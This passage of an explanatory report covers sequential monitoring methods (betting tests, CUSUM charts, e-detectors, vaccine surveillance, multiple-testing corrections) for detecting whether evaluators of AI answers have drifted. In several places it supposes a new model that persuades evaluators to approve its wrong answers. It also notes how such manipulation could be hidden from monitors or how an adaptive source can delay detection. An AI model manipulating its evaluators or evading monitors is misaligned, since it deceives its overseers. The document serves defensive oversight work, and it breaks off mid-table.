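Since the wealth grows by multiplication, its expected speed is easiest to calculate in logarithms. If the true rate is 46%, the logarithm of the wealth rises on average by

0.46 × ln(0.46 / 0.41) + 0.54 × ln(0.54 / 0.59) ≈ 0.0051

per judgment. It has to reach ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes about 590 judgments on average. The time varies widely. Half of all alarms would come within about 450 judgments, but one in ten would take more than about 1,200.

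The 590 is lower than the 1,540 judgments per group calculated earlier for a two-group comparison, partly because the bet assumes that the operators already know the 41% baseline, looks only for a rise, and is tuned to the exact size of that rise. Also, 590 is an average waiting time, while 1,540 is a fixed sample size that gives 80% power.

A fairer comparison is with a fixed test that also has a known baseline and a one-sided 5% level. That test needs about 600 judgments for 80% power. After 600 judgments, the bet would have raised an alarm about 65% of the time, and it would need about 850 to reach 80%. The bet needs more judgments because it lets operators check the results as often as they like. However, it often finishes sooner than the fixed test, and operators who have no result after 600 judgments can continue.

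Molitor and colleagues show the same trade-off in data from 18,021 Europeans who chose between hypothetical asylum seekers. At the end of the study, ordinary confidence intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while the wider anytime-valid intervals excluded it for 20. However, the strongest effect would have been clear after about 400 respondents.

If the operators don't know the baseline, they can bet on pairs of wrong answers, one from the old model and one from the new. If the two models' false-approval rates are equal, then among pairs where evaluators approve exactly one answer, it should be the new model's half the time. Detecting a rise from 41% to 46% this way takes about 1,200 pairs on average, which is twice as many new-model judgments as with a known baseline.

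### What a badly tuned bet costs

The operators won't know the size of a shift in advance. If they guess it wrong, Ville's inequality still limits false alarms, but detection can become much slower. The table gives the average wait when the true rate is 46%.

| Rate the bet is tuned to | Average judgments before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 43% | about 900 |
| 46% | about 590 |
| 48% | about 700 |
| 51% | over 25,000 |

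Overestimating the shift does more harm than underestimating it. A gambler who expects a 51% approval rate stakes so much on approvals that losses on rejections wipe out nearly all the gains. The bet tuned to 46% has the same weakness with smaller shifts, and its wealth tends to shrink if the true rate is below about 43.5%. After a rise of only 2 points, to 43%, it would have about a 55% chance of raising an alarm, however long it ran.

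Ramdas and colleagues describe hedging by dividing the initial money among several bets. Suppose the gambler puts 20 cents on each of five rates, one of which is 46%. The 46% bet takes about 900 judgments on average to multiply its share by 100, and by then the total must have reached $20. This is slower than putting all the money on the right rate at the start, but much faster than putting it all on a badly wrong one.

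The wait also grows if the shift comes late. While the rate stays at 41%, a bet tuned to 46% loses money. After 1,000 judgments at that rate, less than one cent would typically be left, and detecting the shift would then take about 1,600 more judgments. Li's test reduces this loss by setting each stake from past anchor scores, so it bets little while nothing seems wrong. The operators could also start a new bet every week, but each would add another chance of a false alarm. They would then need to consider the average run length, the measure that hospitals use for surgical charts.

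A wrong baseline is more serious because it undermines the guarantee. If the judge's unchanged false-approval rate is 42% but the odds are calculated using 41%, the probability of a false alarm rises from at most 5% to about 16%. If the true rate is 44%, a false alarm is eventually certain. An error of 1 percentage point would not be unusual, since a baseline estimated from 1,540 judgments has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

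Li avoided this problem by reusing stored scores in the simulation, so the original judge's average gap on the 200 anchors was known exactly. People do not give the same verdict every time, and their false-approval rate changes from month to month. Several judgments from one lenient rater also break the assumption that each new approval has a 41% probability. Molitor and colleagues handle repeated judgments by treating each respondent, rather than each choice, as the unit of data.

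*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) offers another remedy for uncertain odds. It monitors AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and estimates the odds from past runs. The 1/α threshold requires exact odds, so *E-valuator* sets its threshold from other runs known to have succeeded. It needs at least 59 such runs to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. Collecting that many is easy for short computer tasks, but few companies could supply 59 separate histories of human rating in which they knew nothing had changed.

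### Did the system change or the judge?

Li's monitor was meant both to detect changes in the judge and to determine whether such changes explained falling product scores. It therefore ran a second group of bets on the product's answers. A cheap judge scored every answer, the expensive judge scored 30% of them, and the bets grew when quality fell noticeably below its usual level for any combination of criterion and topic.

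A change in the judge can affect both groups of bets, but a change in the product cannot affect the bets on the frozen anchors, because the anchor text stays the same. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of answers after the product alarm (the guard window), Li's rule attributes the change to the judge. If the product alarm comes first and no anchor alarm follows within that window, the rule attributes the change to the product.

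The rule works only if the anchors produce their alarm in time. Li tested it on 120 HelpSteer2 streams in which the judge had received the strict prompt. With a guard window of 50 answers, it reached a wrong verdict against the product in 29 of them. Widening the window to 300 reduced this to 10. On the summaries, where the strict prompt had a larger effect, the errors fell from 5 to none. But with the wider window, a team has to wait longer before it can trust a verdict against its product.

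With too few anchors, the verdict can be wrong more often than right. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25 and used 50 anchors, scoring one after every 20 product answers. The rule attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams where only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors, scored one after every five answers, it never made this error.

In half of the 120 streams with the strict prompt, the product had also become worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those streams, reasoning that a changed judge makes the product scores unreliable. A team that received this verdict would still have to set a new baseline with the changed judge and retest the product, or it might miss a real fault.

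When only the product changed, the monitor detected the fall in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 56 of 60 streams of summaries. It cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every answer. A version at 21% of the cost missed most of the product's failures. Li pooled the anchors across topics, so a change in the judge that affected only one topic, such as programming, would be harder to detect.

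### Anchors for human raters

A company could also give its human raters anchors by mixing old answers that have trusted labels into their ordinary work. It would then bet on whether the false-approval rate for those answers had risen. If shorter deadlines or new instructions made raters more lenient in general, they would approve more of the old wrong answers, and the company would see the increase.

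Anchors would not reveal persuasion that works only through new outputs. Suppose a new model argues so well that evaluators approve 60% of its wrong answers instead of 41%. The anchors are old answers that contain none of its arguments, so evaluators may judge them exactly as before. Under Li's rule, an alarm on new answers but not on anchors means that the system changed and the judge did not. When monitoring for manipulation, this is the suspicious pattern, because the new model may be more persuasive, although its remaining errors may instead be harder to spot.

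An anchor alarm is also harder to interpret when the judges are people. Li's attribution depends on the product being unable to change how the judge scores frozen items, but a new model may also lower people's standards for old answers. The model would then be causing the shift in anchor scores, and attributing that shift to the judge alone would wrongly clear the model. A control group of raters who haven't been exposed to the new model guards against this mistake.

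People may also recognize the anchors. In *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk*, 33 radiologists read ten chest X-rays and, at least a day later, read six of them again mixed with six new ones. They said they remembered 50% of the repeated images and 20% of the new ones. The study deliberately made recognition easy, and text may be more or less memorable than an X-ray. But a rater who recognizes an anchor may repeat the earlier verdict, or suspect a test and take unusual care. Either response could hide a decline in ordinary work, so unchanged verdicts on the anchors are weaker evidence of stability than changed verdicts are of drift.

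A long gap between repetitions helps. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of how lighting affects the reading of brain scans, more than six months passed before radiologists saw the same images again. With a large workforce, it is better to show each anchor to each rater only once. Suppose 20 raters each make 100 judgments a day, two of them on wrong-answer anchors. That gives 40 anchor judgments a day, enough to detect a rise from 41% to 46% in about 15 working days on average if the judgments are independent. A set of 200 anchors would last 100 working days before anyone saw a repeat. The company should also include some right answers, because raters who noticed that every old-looking answer was wrong could reject them all on sight.

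### Tolerating harmless change

Betting can also test a model's outputs directly, without waiting for evaluators to react. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) gave the same prompts to an old and a new model and automatically scored each response for a behavior such as toxicity. A small neural network used earlier scores to learn how to bet that the two models differed.

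Almost any update changes a model slightly, so a test for any difference would eventually raise an alarm about a harmless update. Richter and colleagues therefore added a tolerance, ε. After each prompt, they divide the gambler's wealth by e^ε. The gains from a difference smaller than the tolerance are too small to offset this division, so the wealth tends to grow only when the difference is larger.

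They first ran the test with no tolerance, on models whose safety training they had removed. For Meta's Llama 3, it detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 responses. When they compared a model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

For toxicity, they set the tolerance to the change in scores caused by altering only the settings that control randomness in Llama 3's responses. The test still detected all five versions of the model that they had trained further on unrelated tasks. For translation, they set the tolerance to the difference that better prompting made. The test still distinguished a much stronger translation model in nearly every run after 100 responses.

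Setting the tolerance close to the true difference is risky because the operators can only estimate that difference. In two such cases, 3 of 24 tests raised an alarm when the difference should have been within the tolerance. If the false-alarm rate were really 5%, three or more alarms would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence of a fault.

A monitor of human raters can allow for small errors in its baseline and some ordinary variation from month to month. If the operators choose to ignore any false-approval rate up to 43%, they can set the odds at 43% instead of 41%. The chance of a false alarm then stays within 5% as long as the rate never exceeds 43%. But detecting a true rate of 46% takes about 1,650 judgments on average instead of 590.

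Auditing a new model's outputs would complement anchors. If its answers became more assertive and evaluators approved more of the wrong ones, but their verdicts on anchors stayed the same, persuasion would be a more plausible explanation than evaluators becoming less careful in general. Assertiveness is fairly easy to score automatically. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that measuring deception is still an open problem, and that their test is not designed to find behavior that appears only in rare circumstances.

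## Surgical outcome charts: detection delay against false alarms

A betting test is slow to detect a shift that comes late, because its losses from the period when nothing was wrong must first be recovered. Hospitals face the same difficulty, because a surgeon may operate safely for years before results worsen. Many use the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. CUSUM is a change-point test, meaning it is designed to detect a shift that begins at an unknown time.

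### How the chart works

The chart keeps a running score, which starts at zero. After each operation, the hospital updates it:

new score = max(0, old score + W)

W is the log-likelihood ratio of the outcome. To calculate it, the hospital divides the outcome's probability if results have worsened by its probability if they have not, then takes the logarithm. Suppose complications normally follow 10% of operations, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 20%. A complication adds ln(0.20 / 0.10), or 0.69, to the score. An operation without one adds ln(0.80 / 0.90), or −0.12, so about six such operations cancel one complication. The hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h.

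The score cannot fall below zero, so a surgeon's years of good results do not build up a credit that would hide a later decline. The reset also means the chart can detect a decline without anyone specifying when it began, because the score always equals the largest total of W counted from any past operation to the latest one, or zero if every such total is negative.

A simpler chart adds up the difference between observed and expected complications and never resets. Surgeons find it easy to read, but a good run can mask a bad one. In simulations, Steiner and Woodall (2016, *Debate*) found that the CUSUM was much better at detecting changes. They also warned that combining results over long periods before testing them can delay detection.

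A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designers cannot limit the chance of one to 5% for all time, as they could with a betting test. Instead, they specify an average run length, which is the mean number of observations before a false alarm. They then try to minimize the detection delay, the number of observations between a real shift and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold h increases both the average run length and the detection delay.

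### Alarms in Lyon and England

In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) built charts for 45 surgeons at university hospitals in Lyon. They looked for a doubling or halving of the rate of major adverse events, such as deaths and unplanned reoperations. They describe in detail one digestive surgeon who performed 145 operations in 14 months.

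This surgeon's chart signaled an improvement at operation 33, deteriorations at operations 52 and 90, and further improvements at operations 101 and 128. The last time the score was zero before each signal gives a rough estimate of when the change began. By that estimate, the second deterioration began around operation 67, so the alarm came 23 operations later. The surgeon had three more adverse events than expected in that stretch. But over all 145 operations, the surgeon had 2.5 fewer than expected, so the final total would not have indicated a problem.

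Two of the improvements began when the surgeon returned from holidays. Fatigue may explain the earlier deterioration, but Cordier and colleagues noticed the coincidence only after seeing the chart, and chance can easily produce two or three extra events. They also built the charts retrospectively, so nobody investigated the alarms while the operations were recent.

English hospitals receive alarms from charts in regular use. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) studied a system that Imperial College London has run since 2007, in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. It charts deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals. Soon after it started, the system was critical in triggering an investigation of Stafford Hospital. The investigation found severe failings in emergency care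 and led to a public inquiry.

Imperial sets each chart's threshold so that the estimated chance of a false alarm is 0.1% a year. With more than 16,000 charts, the system would still produce about 16 false alarms a year. Vaccine surveillance has the same problem. Cecil and colleagues estimated that chance alone could explain up to 19% of the 255 alerts between January 2011 and November 2013.

The risk of death fell by an average of 61% in the nine months after an alert. Much of the fall came too early to be a response to the letter informing the hospital, which typically went out 15 weeks after the score crossed the threshold. Average deaths for the affected diagnosis or procedure dropped from 3.8 a month in the quarter before the alert to 2.5 in the quarter after it. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves, but results also tend to return toward normal after the kind of unusually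 bad run that triggers an alarm, even if nobody acts. If a company retrained its evaluators after an alarm and the false-approval rate fell, it would have the same trouble knowing whether the training had helped.

Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, examined what investigators found after the alerts. England's health regulator pursued 154 of them. In 69% of these cases, hospitals reported that they could improve care, and in 25% they reported failings that might have affected patients. Half the cases involved problems with how the hospital had coded patients' conditions, often alongside problems with care.

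The 69% is not the share of alarms that were true, because the hospitals investigated themselves and a review of patients' notes might find something to improve even where there had been no alarm. The coding problems have a close equivalent in AI evaluation, where an alarm may come from faulty labels rather than a change in the raters.

### The same chart for evaluators

Suppose a company knows that its evaluators normally approve 41% of wrong answers and wants to detect a rise to 46%. Each approval of a wrong answer adds ln(0.46 / 0.41), or 0.115, to the score, and each correct rejection subtracts 0.089. These changes are the logarithms of the multipliers in the betting test, so the chart is equivalent to that test with the gambler's money reset to $1 whenever it falls below $1.

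A threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.21, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 judgments. The guarantee follows from a betting argument in which a new gambler arrives with $1 at every judgment and bets on all the judgments that follow. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so on average the gamblers together hold as much money as they brought. The chart's score is the logarithm of the richest gambler's money, so it reaches 9.21 only when that gambler has at least $10,000. By then the gamblers must have brought at least $10,000 on average, which takes at least 10,000 judgments at $1 each.

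This guarantee is very cautious. Gamblers who arrived at about the same time as the richest one will have won nearly as much, so the total is far above $10,000 when the alarm comes. A closer approximation for small shifts is

average run length ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D₀

where D₀ is the average fall in the score per judgment, before any resets, when nothing has changed. Here D₀ is 0.0051, and the formula gives a run length of about 2 million judgments for h = 9.21. A threshold of about 4 is enough for a run length of 10,000.

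The cautious rule also sets a higher threshold than surgical charts need. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) calculated that a threshold of 4.54 gave an average run length of 7,500 operations. The cautious rule would require ln(7,500), or 8.92. A company can find its own lower threshold by simulating many streams of judgments at the normal false-approval rate. But if real judgments are less independent than the simulated ones, false alarms will be more frequent than planned.

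### How long detection takes

The delay depends on how much evidence each judgment provides. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this as the average value of W when the shift is real. If the false-approval rate rises from p0 to p1, the divergence is

D = p1 × ln(p1 / p0) + (1 − p1) × ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))

For a rise from 41% to 46%, the divergence D is 0.0051, the same as the average gain per judgment in the betting test. D is zero when the two rates are equal, and for small shifts it grows roughly with the square of the shift.

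In 1971, Gary Lorden derived an approximation for the shortest possible average delay when the average run length is long:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

This result, which Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) restate in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, refers to the worst case. For a CUSUM, the worst case is that the score is at zero when the shift begins. George Moustakides later proved that no procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM, provided the CUSUM's designers know the rates before and after the shift.

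The table applies Lorden's formula to an average run length of 10,000 judgments. The last column uses a closer approximation, (h − 1 + e^−h) / D, with the threshold h set to give a run length of about 10,000. Each row assumes a chart tuned to the rise in that row.

| Rise from 41% | Divergence | Delay by Lorden's formula | Delay by the closer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.1 points | 0.118 | 78 | about 50 |
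| 10 points | 0.0203 | 450 | 210 |
| 5 points | 0.0051 | 1,800 | 590 |
| 2 points | 0.00082 | 11,200 | 1,900 |
| 1 point | 0.00021 | 44,700 | 3,600 |

The chart would almost immediately detect a shift as large as the one Wen and colleagues measured. It would take about 590 judgments to detect a 5-point rise, which matches the betting test's average when the shift is present from the start. The chart's delay stays about the same if the shift comes after thousands of ordinary judgments. In exchange, the company accepts an occasional false alarm.

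Lorden's formula fails for a 1-point rise. It gives a delay of 44,700 judgments, but the chart raises an alarm every 10,000 judgments on average even when nothing has changed, and a rise in approvals can only bring the alarm sooner. The formula holds when the run length is long enough for the evidence from a real shift to stand out from chance, and 10,000 judgments are too few for a 1-point rise because each judgment provides so little evidence.

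The closer approximation gives a delay of 3,600 judgments, but the chart would raise alarms less than three times as often after a 1-point rise as when nothing has changed, so an alarm would be weak evidence of a rise. If the company increased the run length to 1 million judgments to make alarms stronger evidence, the delay would grow to about 21,000.

The trade-off is better for larger shifts. For a 5-point rise, each tenfold increase in the average run length adds about 450 judgments to the delay, which is about 590 judgments at a run length of 10,000 and 1,030 at 100,000. A company that wants fewer false alarms can therefore have them a tenth as often while waiting less than twice as long to detect a real shift.

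Suppose a company again collects 40 judgments a day on wrong answers with trusted labels. With a run length of 10,000 judgments, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 250 working days. It would detect a 5-point rise in 15 working days, the same as the betting test, a 2-point rise in 47, and a 1-point rise in 90. If the company updated its model every month, only rises of about 5 points or more would usually trigger an alarm before the next update. The smallest shift that a chart can usefully detect therefore depends on how soon the company needs to know and how many false alarms it will tolerate.

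The chart also slows only modestly if its designers misjudge the size of the shift. If they tune it for a rise to 51% but the true rate becomes 46%, the delay is about 700 judgments instead of 590. With the same mistake, the betting test took over 25,000 judgments on average, because it had no reset to limit its losses.

These calculations assume that the size and timing of the shift do not depend on the chart. Ramtin and colleagues prove that a source can greatly delay detection by adapting to a known detection threshold.

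### Choosing a threshold for a fixed period

The average run length can be misleading, because a chart may raise a false alarm much sooner. With an average of 10,000 judgments, there is still roughly a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000.

*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) argues that this makes the average run length hard for hospital staff to choose. The researchers instead choose the probability of a false alarm over one year. They simulate many series of ordinary results, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only 5% of those scores exceed it.

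When these charts were applied to Bavarian hospital data for 2017, 34 of 261 raised an alarm. If every hospital had performed normally and each threshold had worked as intended, about 13 would have done so by chance. Some of the alarms were therefore probably real, but the charts could not show which.

Small hospitals were a particular problem. If a complication normally affects 1.25% of patients and a hospital treats seven patients a year, it has a 92% chance of seeing no complications in a given year. If the odds of a complication double, that chance is still 84%. Such a short series contains little information, whatever threshold is chosen.

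A chart for each rater would have the same weakness. A rater who judges ten wrong answers a week would need more than a year to provide 590 judgments, while 100 such raters would provide them in less than a week. Pooling their judgments makes sense if a model influences most raters, but works less well if it influences only a few, because the other raters' unchanged judgments dilute the shift.

### Adjusting for patients and for items

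A surgeon who starts to accept sicker patients will have more deaths, even if their skill hasn't changed. Risk adjustment accounts for this by giving each patient an estimated probability of death, p, based on information available before the operation.

The chart then tests whether the odds of death have changed from p / (1 − p), the odds implied by each patient's risk p. To detect a rise in the odds by a factor of R, it adds ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) to the score for each death and subtracts ln(1 − p + Rp) for each survival.

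In the cardiac surgery data that Wittenberg used, the lowest-risk patients had about a 2.5% chance of dying within 30 days. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of such a patient adds 0.67 to the score and a survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 20% risk, a death adds 0.51 and a survival subtracts 0.18. An unexpected death or survival therefore changes the score more than an expected one.

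Even with risk adjustment, the false-alarm rate depends on the mix of patients. Wittenberg varied this mix in 102,771 scenarios while keeping the surgeon's performance the same. With the original mix, the threshold gave an average run length of 7,500 operations. This fell to about 4,300 in an artificial high-risk mix and rose to about 12,400 in an artificial low-risk mix. The average risk affected the run length much more than the shape of the risk distribution did.

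This happens because operations on high-risk patients provide more information. When death is very unlikely, a survival barely moves the score, so the chart has fewer chances to raise an alarm of either kind. For the same reason, detection is faster with high-risk patients. After Wittenberg reset the threshold for each mix to restore the run length of 7,500, the chart took an average of 142 operations to detect doubled odds in the high-risk mix, 209 in the original and 296 in the low-risk mix.

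In one of Wittenberg's simulated series, patients became sicker after the 200th operation and the chart raised a false alarm at the 349th. In another, the surgeon's results worsened just as patients became healthier, and the chart raised no alarm. Each series is only one example, but they show why Wittenberg recommends either monitoring the patient mix alongside the results or updating the threshold as the mix changes.

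Item difficulty plays the same role for evaluators. Suppose they approve 21% of easy-to-spot wrong answers and 61% of hard ones. If half the wrong answers are hard to spot, the false-approval rate is 41%. If that share rises to five in eight, the rate rises to 46%, even though the evaluators judge each kind as well as before. A chart that didn't adjust for difficulty would count this 5-point rise as worse judgment and raise an alarm after about 590 judgments on average.

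An adjusted chart would use separate baselines of 21% for easy wrong answers and 61% for hard ones. If it looked for the same change in odds as a rise from 41% to 46%, approving an easy wrong answer would add 0.157 to the score, and approving a hard one would add 0.075. A change in the mix of easy and hard answers would no longer raise the score, though it could still alter the average run length, as it does in surgery.

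The company has to estimate difficulty without using evaluators' reactions to the new model. If a persuasive model led evaluators to approve more wrong answers and the company therefore classed those answers as hard, the adjustment would hide the manipulation. Cordier and colleagues avoided a similar mistake by using only facts known before surgery, and fitted their risk models on a separate set of operations. A company could likewise estimate difficulty from the question alone, or from how often evaluators approve the old model's wrong answers to it.

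This does not fully solve the problem, because a more accurate model may make subtler errors on the same questions. Even a small mistake in the baseline can also make false alarms much more frequent. If evaluators' normal false-approval rate is 42% instead of 41%, the chart with a threshold of about 4 raises a false alarm every 4,300 judgments or so on average, instead of every 10,000.

### Charts that need fewer assumptions

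To calculate W, the designers need the probability of each outcome before and after the shift. This is simple when evaluators only approve or reject, but harder when they give scores from 1 to 7, because the distribution of those scores may be unknown.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) removes the need to know the distribution. An e-detector is a statistic that never falls below zero. If nothing has changed, its expected value whenever the operators stop must not exceed the expected number of observations by then. The combined money of the gamblers who arrive one at a time meets this definition. Each gambler can use any e-process, including one that assumes only that the scores have a fixed range and an average no higher than the baseline.

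If the operators raise an alarm when the e-detector reaches 10,000, the average run length is at least 10,000. This guarantee is exact and requires neither a simulation nor independent observations. With bounded scores, it holds as long as the expected value of the next score never exceeds the baseline, whatever the earlier scores were. Several judgments in a row from a lenient rater would still violate this condition, as they do for a betting test.

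Shin and colleagues tested the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's scoring margins from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average margin of −1 point or lower as the old state and looked for a change to an average above +1. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. This shows that the method can work on messy data, though the researchers already knew that the team had improved.

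The guarantee slows detection. A CUSUM with the cautious threshold of 9.21 would take about 1,600 yes-or-no judgments to detect a rise from 41% to 46%, compared with 590 for the threshold set by simulation. The slower chart is the better choice if the company doubts that it can simulate its raters accurately.

Shin and colleagues still require the operators to say in advance which averages count as normal and which as changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) drops this requirement. Its method calculates an e-detector for every distribution that the data might have followed all along. It raises an alarm only when the smallest of these reaches the threshold, which means that no single unchanging distribution fits the data well.

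The company would therefore not need to know that its normal false-approval rate was 41%, or whether to expect a rise or a fall. Saha and Ramdas prove that the average run length is still at least as long as the operators specify. They also show that, in several settings, the delay approaches the logarithm of the run length, divided by the information per observation, as in Lorden's formula. They offer a version that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, as a betting test does, but its delay increases slowly the later the shift occurs.

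The method estimates what is normal from the data, so it needs a long enough record from before the shift. If the company started the chart on the day it introduced a persuasive model, the higher false-approval rate would look normal, so the chart should include judgments from well before that day.

The main version also assumes that observations are independent and that their distribution stays the same until the shift. Human ratings break the second assumption because they vary from month to month. A concurrent control reduces this problem too, if the company charts the difference between the old and new models' false-approval rates.

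## Vaccine safety surveillance: testing many signals at once

Imperial College runs about 16,000 mortality charts, so even a 0.1% yearly chance of a false alarm on each chart means about 16 false alarms a year. A company monitoring evaluators would also want many charts, because a model might mislead people only on medical questions, only in one language or only in long answers. Vaccine safety agencies have monitored several possible harms at once since 2005, and have published what became of their alarms.

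### Weekly monitoring in the Vaccine Safety Datalink

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and health plans that cover about 9 million people. Its rapid cycle analysis tests new vaccines for harm every week. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) describes its use on a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. Each week, eight health plans supplied counts of vaccinations and of certain diagnoses in the 42 days after vaccination, broken down by age, sex and plan.

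The researchers chose the diagnoses in advance. Each had to be clearly defined, serious, already reported after vaccination, and plausibly caused by the vaccine. Guillain-Barré syndrome (a usually temporary paralysis) and facial paralysis met all four conditions. Dizziness would have been too vague, and pilot work had suggested that vague outcomes cause false signals. The researchers also tracked seizures and low platelet counts, mainly to test the system.

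The researchers made two comparisons. The first was with adolescents who had a routine checkup without the vaccine. Strict matching by age, sex, health plan and week would have left about half the vaccinations without a match, so they accepted looser matches. The second was with the number of cases expected from past rates. Those rates come from years of records, so this comparison can detect a rare harm sooner, but it can mislead if doctors have since changed how they diagnose or record the disease.

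### The maximized sequential probability ratio test

The Datalink's first sequential test required analysts to name the increase in risk they were looking for. In *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013), one of its developers recalls that tests of the same vaccine for a 20% increase and for a doubling gave opposite verdicts. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff then developed the maximized sequential probability ratio test, which estimates the increase from the data. Its score is

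LLR = max over r ≥ 1 of ln[P(c cases if the risk is r times normal) / P(c cases if the risk is normal)]

If μ cases are expected from past rates and c have occurred, the score is c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ) when c is larger than μ, and zero otherwise. By week 12 of the meningococcal study, one vaccinated adolescent had developed a low platelet count, compared with 0.083 cases expected from past rates. The score was about 1.6, below the threshold of 2.86. A second case that week would have raised it to 4.45 and produced a signal. No further case occurred for months, and by week 52 the score had fallen to 0.63.

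The score resembles the logarithm of a gambler's wealth in a betting test, except that the best bet is chosen after the results are seen. Ville's inequality does not cover bets chosen this way, so the analysts find the threshold by simulation and must decide in advance when surveillance will end.

Alpha spending is another way to allow for repeated looks. Analysts choose a function that sets how much of the permitted false-alarm probability, α, they may have used by each stage. The table shows two standard functions for α = 5%.

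| Share of the planned data collected | Pocock-type function | O'Brien–Fleming-type function |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

The Pocock-type function makes it easier to raise an alarm early, which suits a serious harm that is spreading quickly. The O'Brien–Fleming type keeps nearly all of the 5% for later looks, so the final test has almost as much power as a single test would. Under either function, analysts can add or skip looks because how much of the 5% they can use by each look depends on how much data they have.

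All these methods can have very little power when the harm is rare. After almost 120,000 meningococcal vaccinations, past rates predicted 0.18 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, and none had occurred. With Lieu and colleagues' threshold, the chance of a signal by then would have been only about 8% if the vaccine had doubled the risk, and about 57% if it had multiplied the risk by ten. Davis calls the lack of a signal reassuring, but adds that a firmer answer needed a considerably larger study.

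### How many signals survived investigation

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years in which the Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. Of the ten signals that appeared, one led to a change in national vaccination policy, and the investigators found the other nine spurious.

Chance alone would not explain nine false signals. Testing five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each requires 25 to 35 tests. With a 5% false-alarm limit per test, chance would produce at most 1.25 to 1.75 false signals on average. Even if the analysts had run every test against each of two comparison groups, the average would be at most 3.5. Yih and colleagues list chance as one cause, along with imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, miscoded records and unsuitable comparison groups.

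*Near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using United Kingdom electronic health records* (Leite, 2018) includes a wider review of 31 studies or systems, mostly American. They produced 11 signals, and investigators confirmed three. The two counts overlap, so they shouldn't be added together, but both imply that most signals were false.

More recent figures are harder to find. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 rapid cycle studies published between 2018 and mid-2024 in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Only six followed up with a more rigorous evaluation. The reviewers, who work for the vaccine maker Pfizer, mention one signal of a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome soon after the launch of a shingles vaccine, but the elevated risk did not last as surveillance continued.

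An early test of the Datalink's method shows how a change in record-keeping can distort a safety comparison. The researchers applied the method to old data on two vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Earlier studies had found that the older "whole-cell" vaccine caused more seizures than the newer "acellular" one, but Davis recalls that the newer vaccine looked worse in the test. The health plans had most likely become better at recording seizures over the years, which made the newer vaccine look riskier. Once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine again had the lower risk.

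Suppose the older vaccine caused 10 seizures per 10,000 children and the newer one 6, but the plans recorded half of all seizures in the earlier period and all of them later. The records would show 5 and 6, so the newer vaccine would look riskier. A company could make the same mistake after improving its trusted labels. Better labelers would catch subtle errors in answers that earlier labelers had marked correct. Evaluators approve most such answers, so the measured false-approval rate would rise even though the evaluators' judgment had not changed.

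### What many tests do to the findings

If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one false finding.

False findings can outnumber true ones even when some of the shifts are real. Suppose a company tests 100 signals at the 0.05 significance level, and 5 of them are real shifts, each of which it has 80% power to detect. It should expect about 4 true findings and 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 false ones.

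Searching for any association produces far more false alarms. Suling and Pigeot (2012), in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, point out that a database of 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions yields 225 million combinations. At the 5% level, chance would produce about 11 million findings. This is a good reason to test a short list chosen in advance, as the Datalink does. Davis warns that researchers who see a signal want to split the data by sex, age and illness, and every split adds tests.

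Two standard corrections make findings more reliable but reduce statistical power. Suppose a company tests whether the false-approval rate has risen in each of ten subjects. The table shows the six smallest p-values, and the other four are above 0.1.

| Subject | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Medicine | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
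| Programming | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Finance | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| History | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Chemistry | 0.047 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

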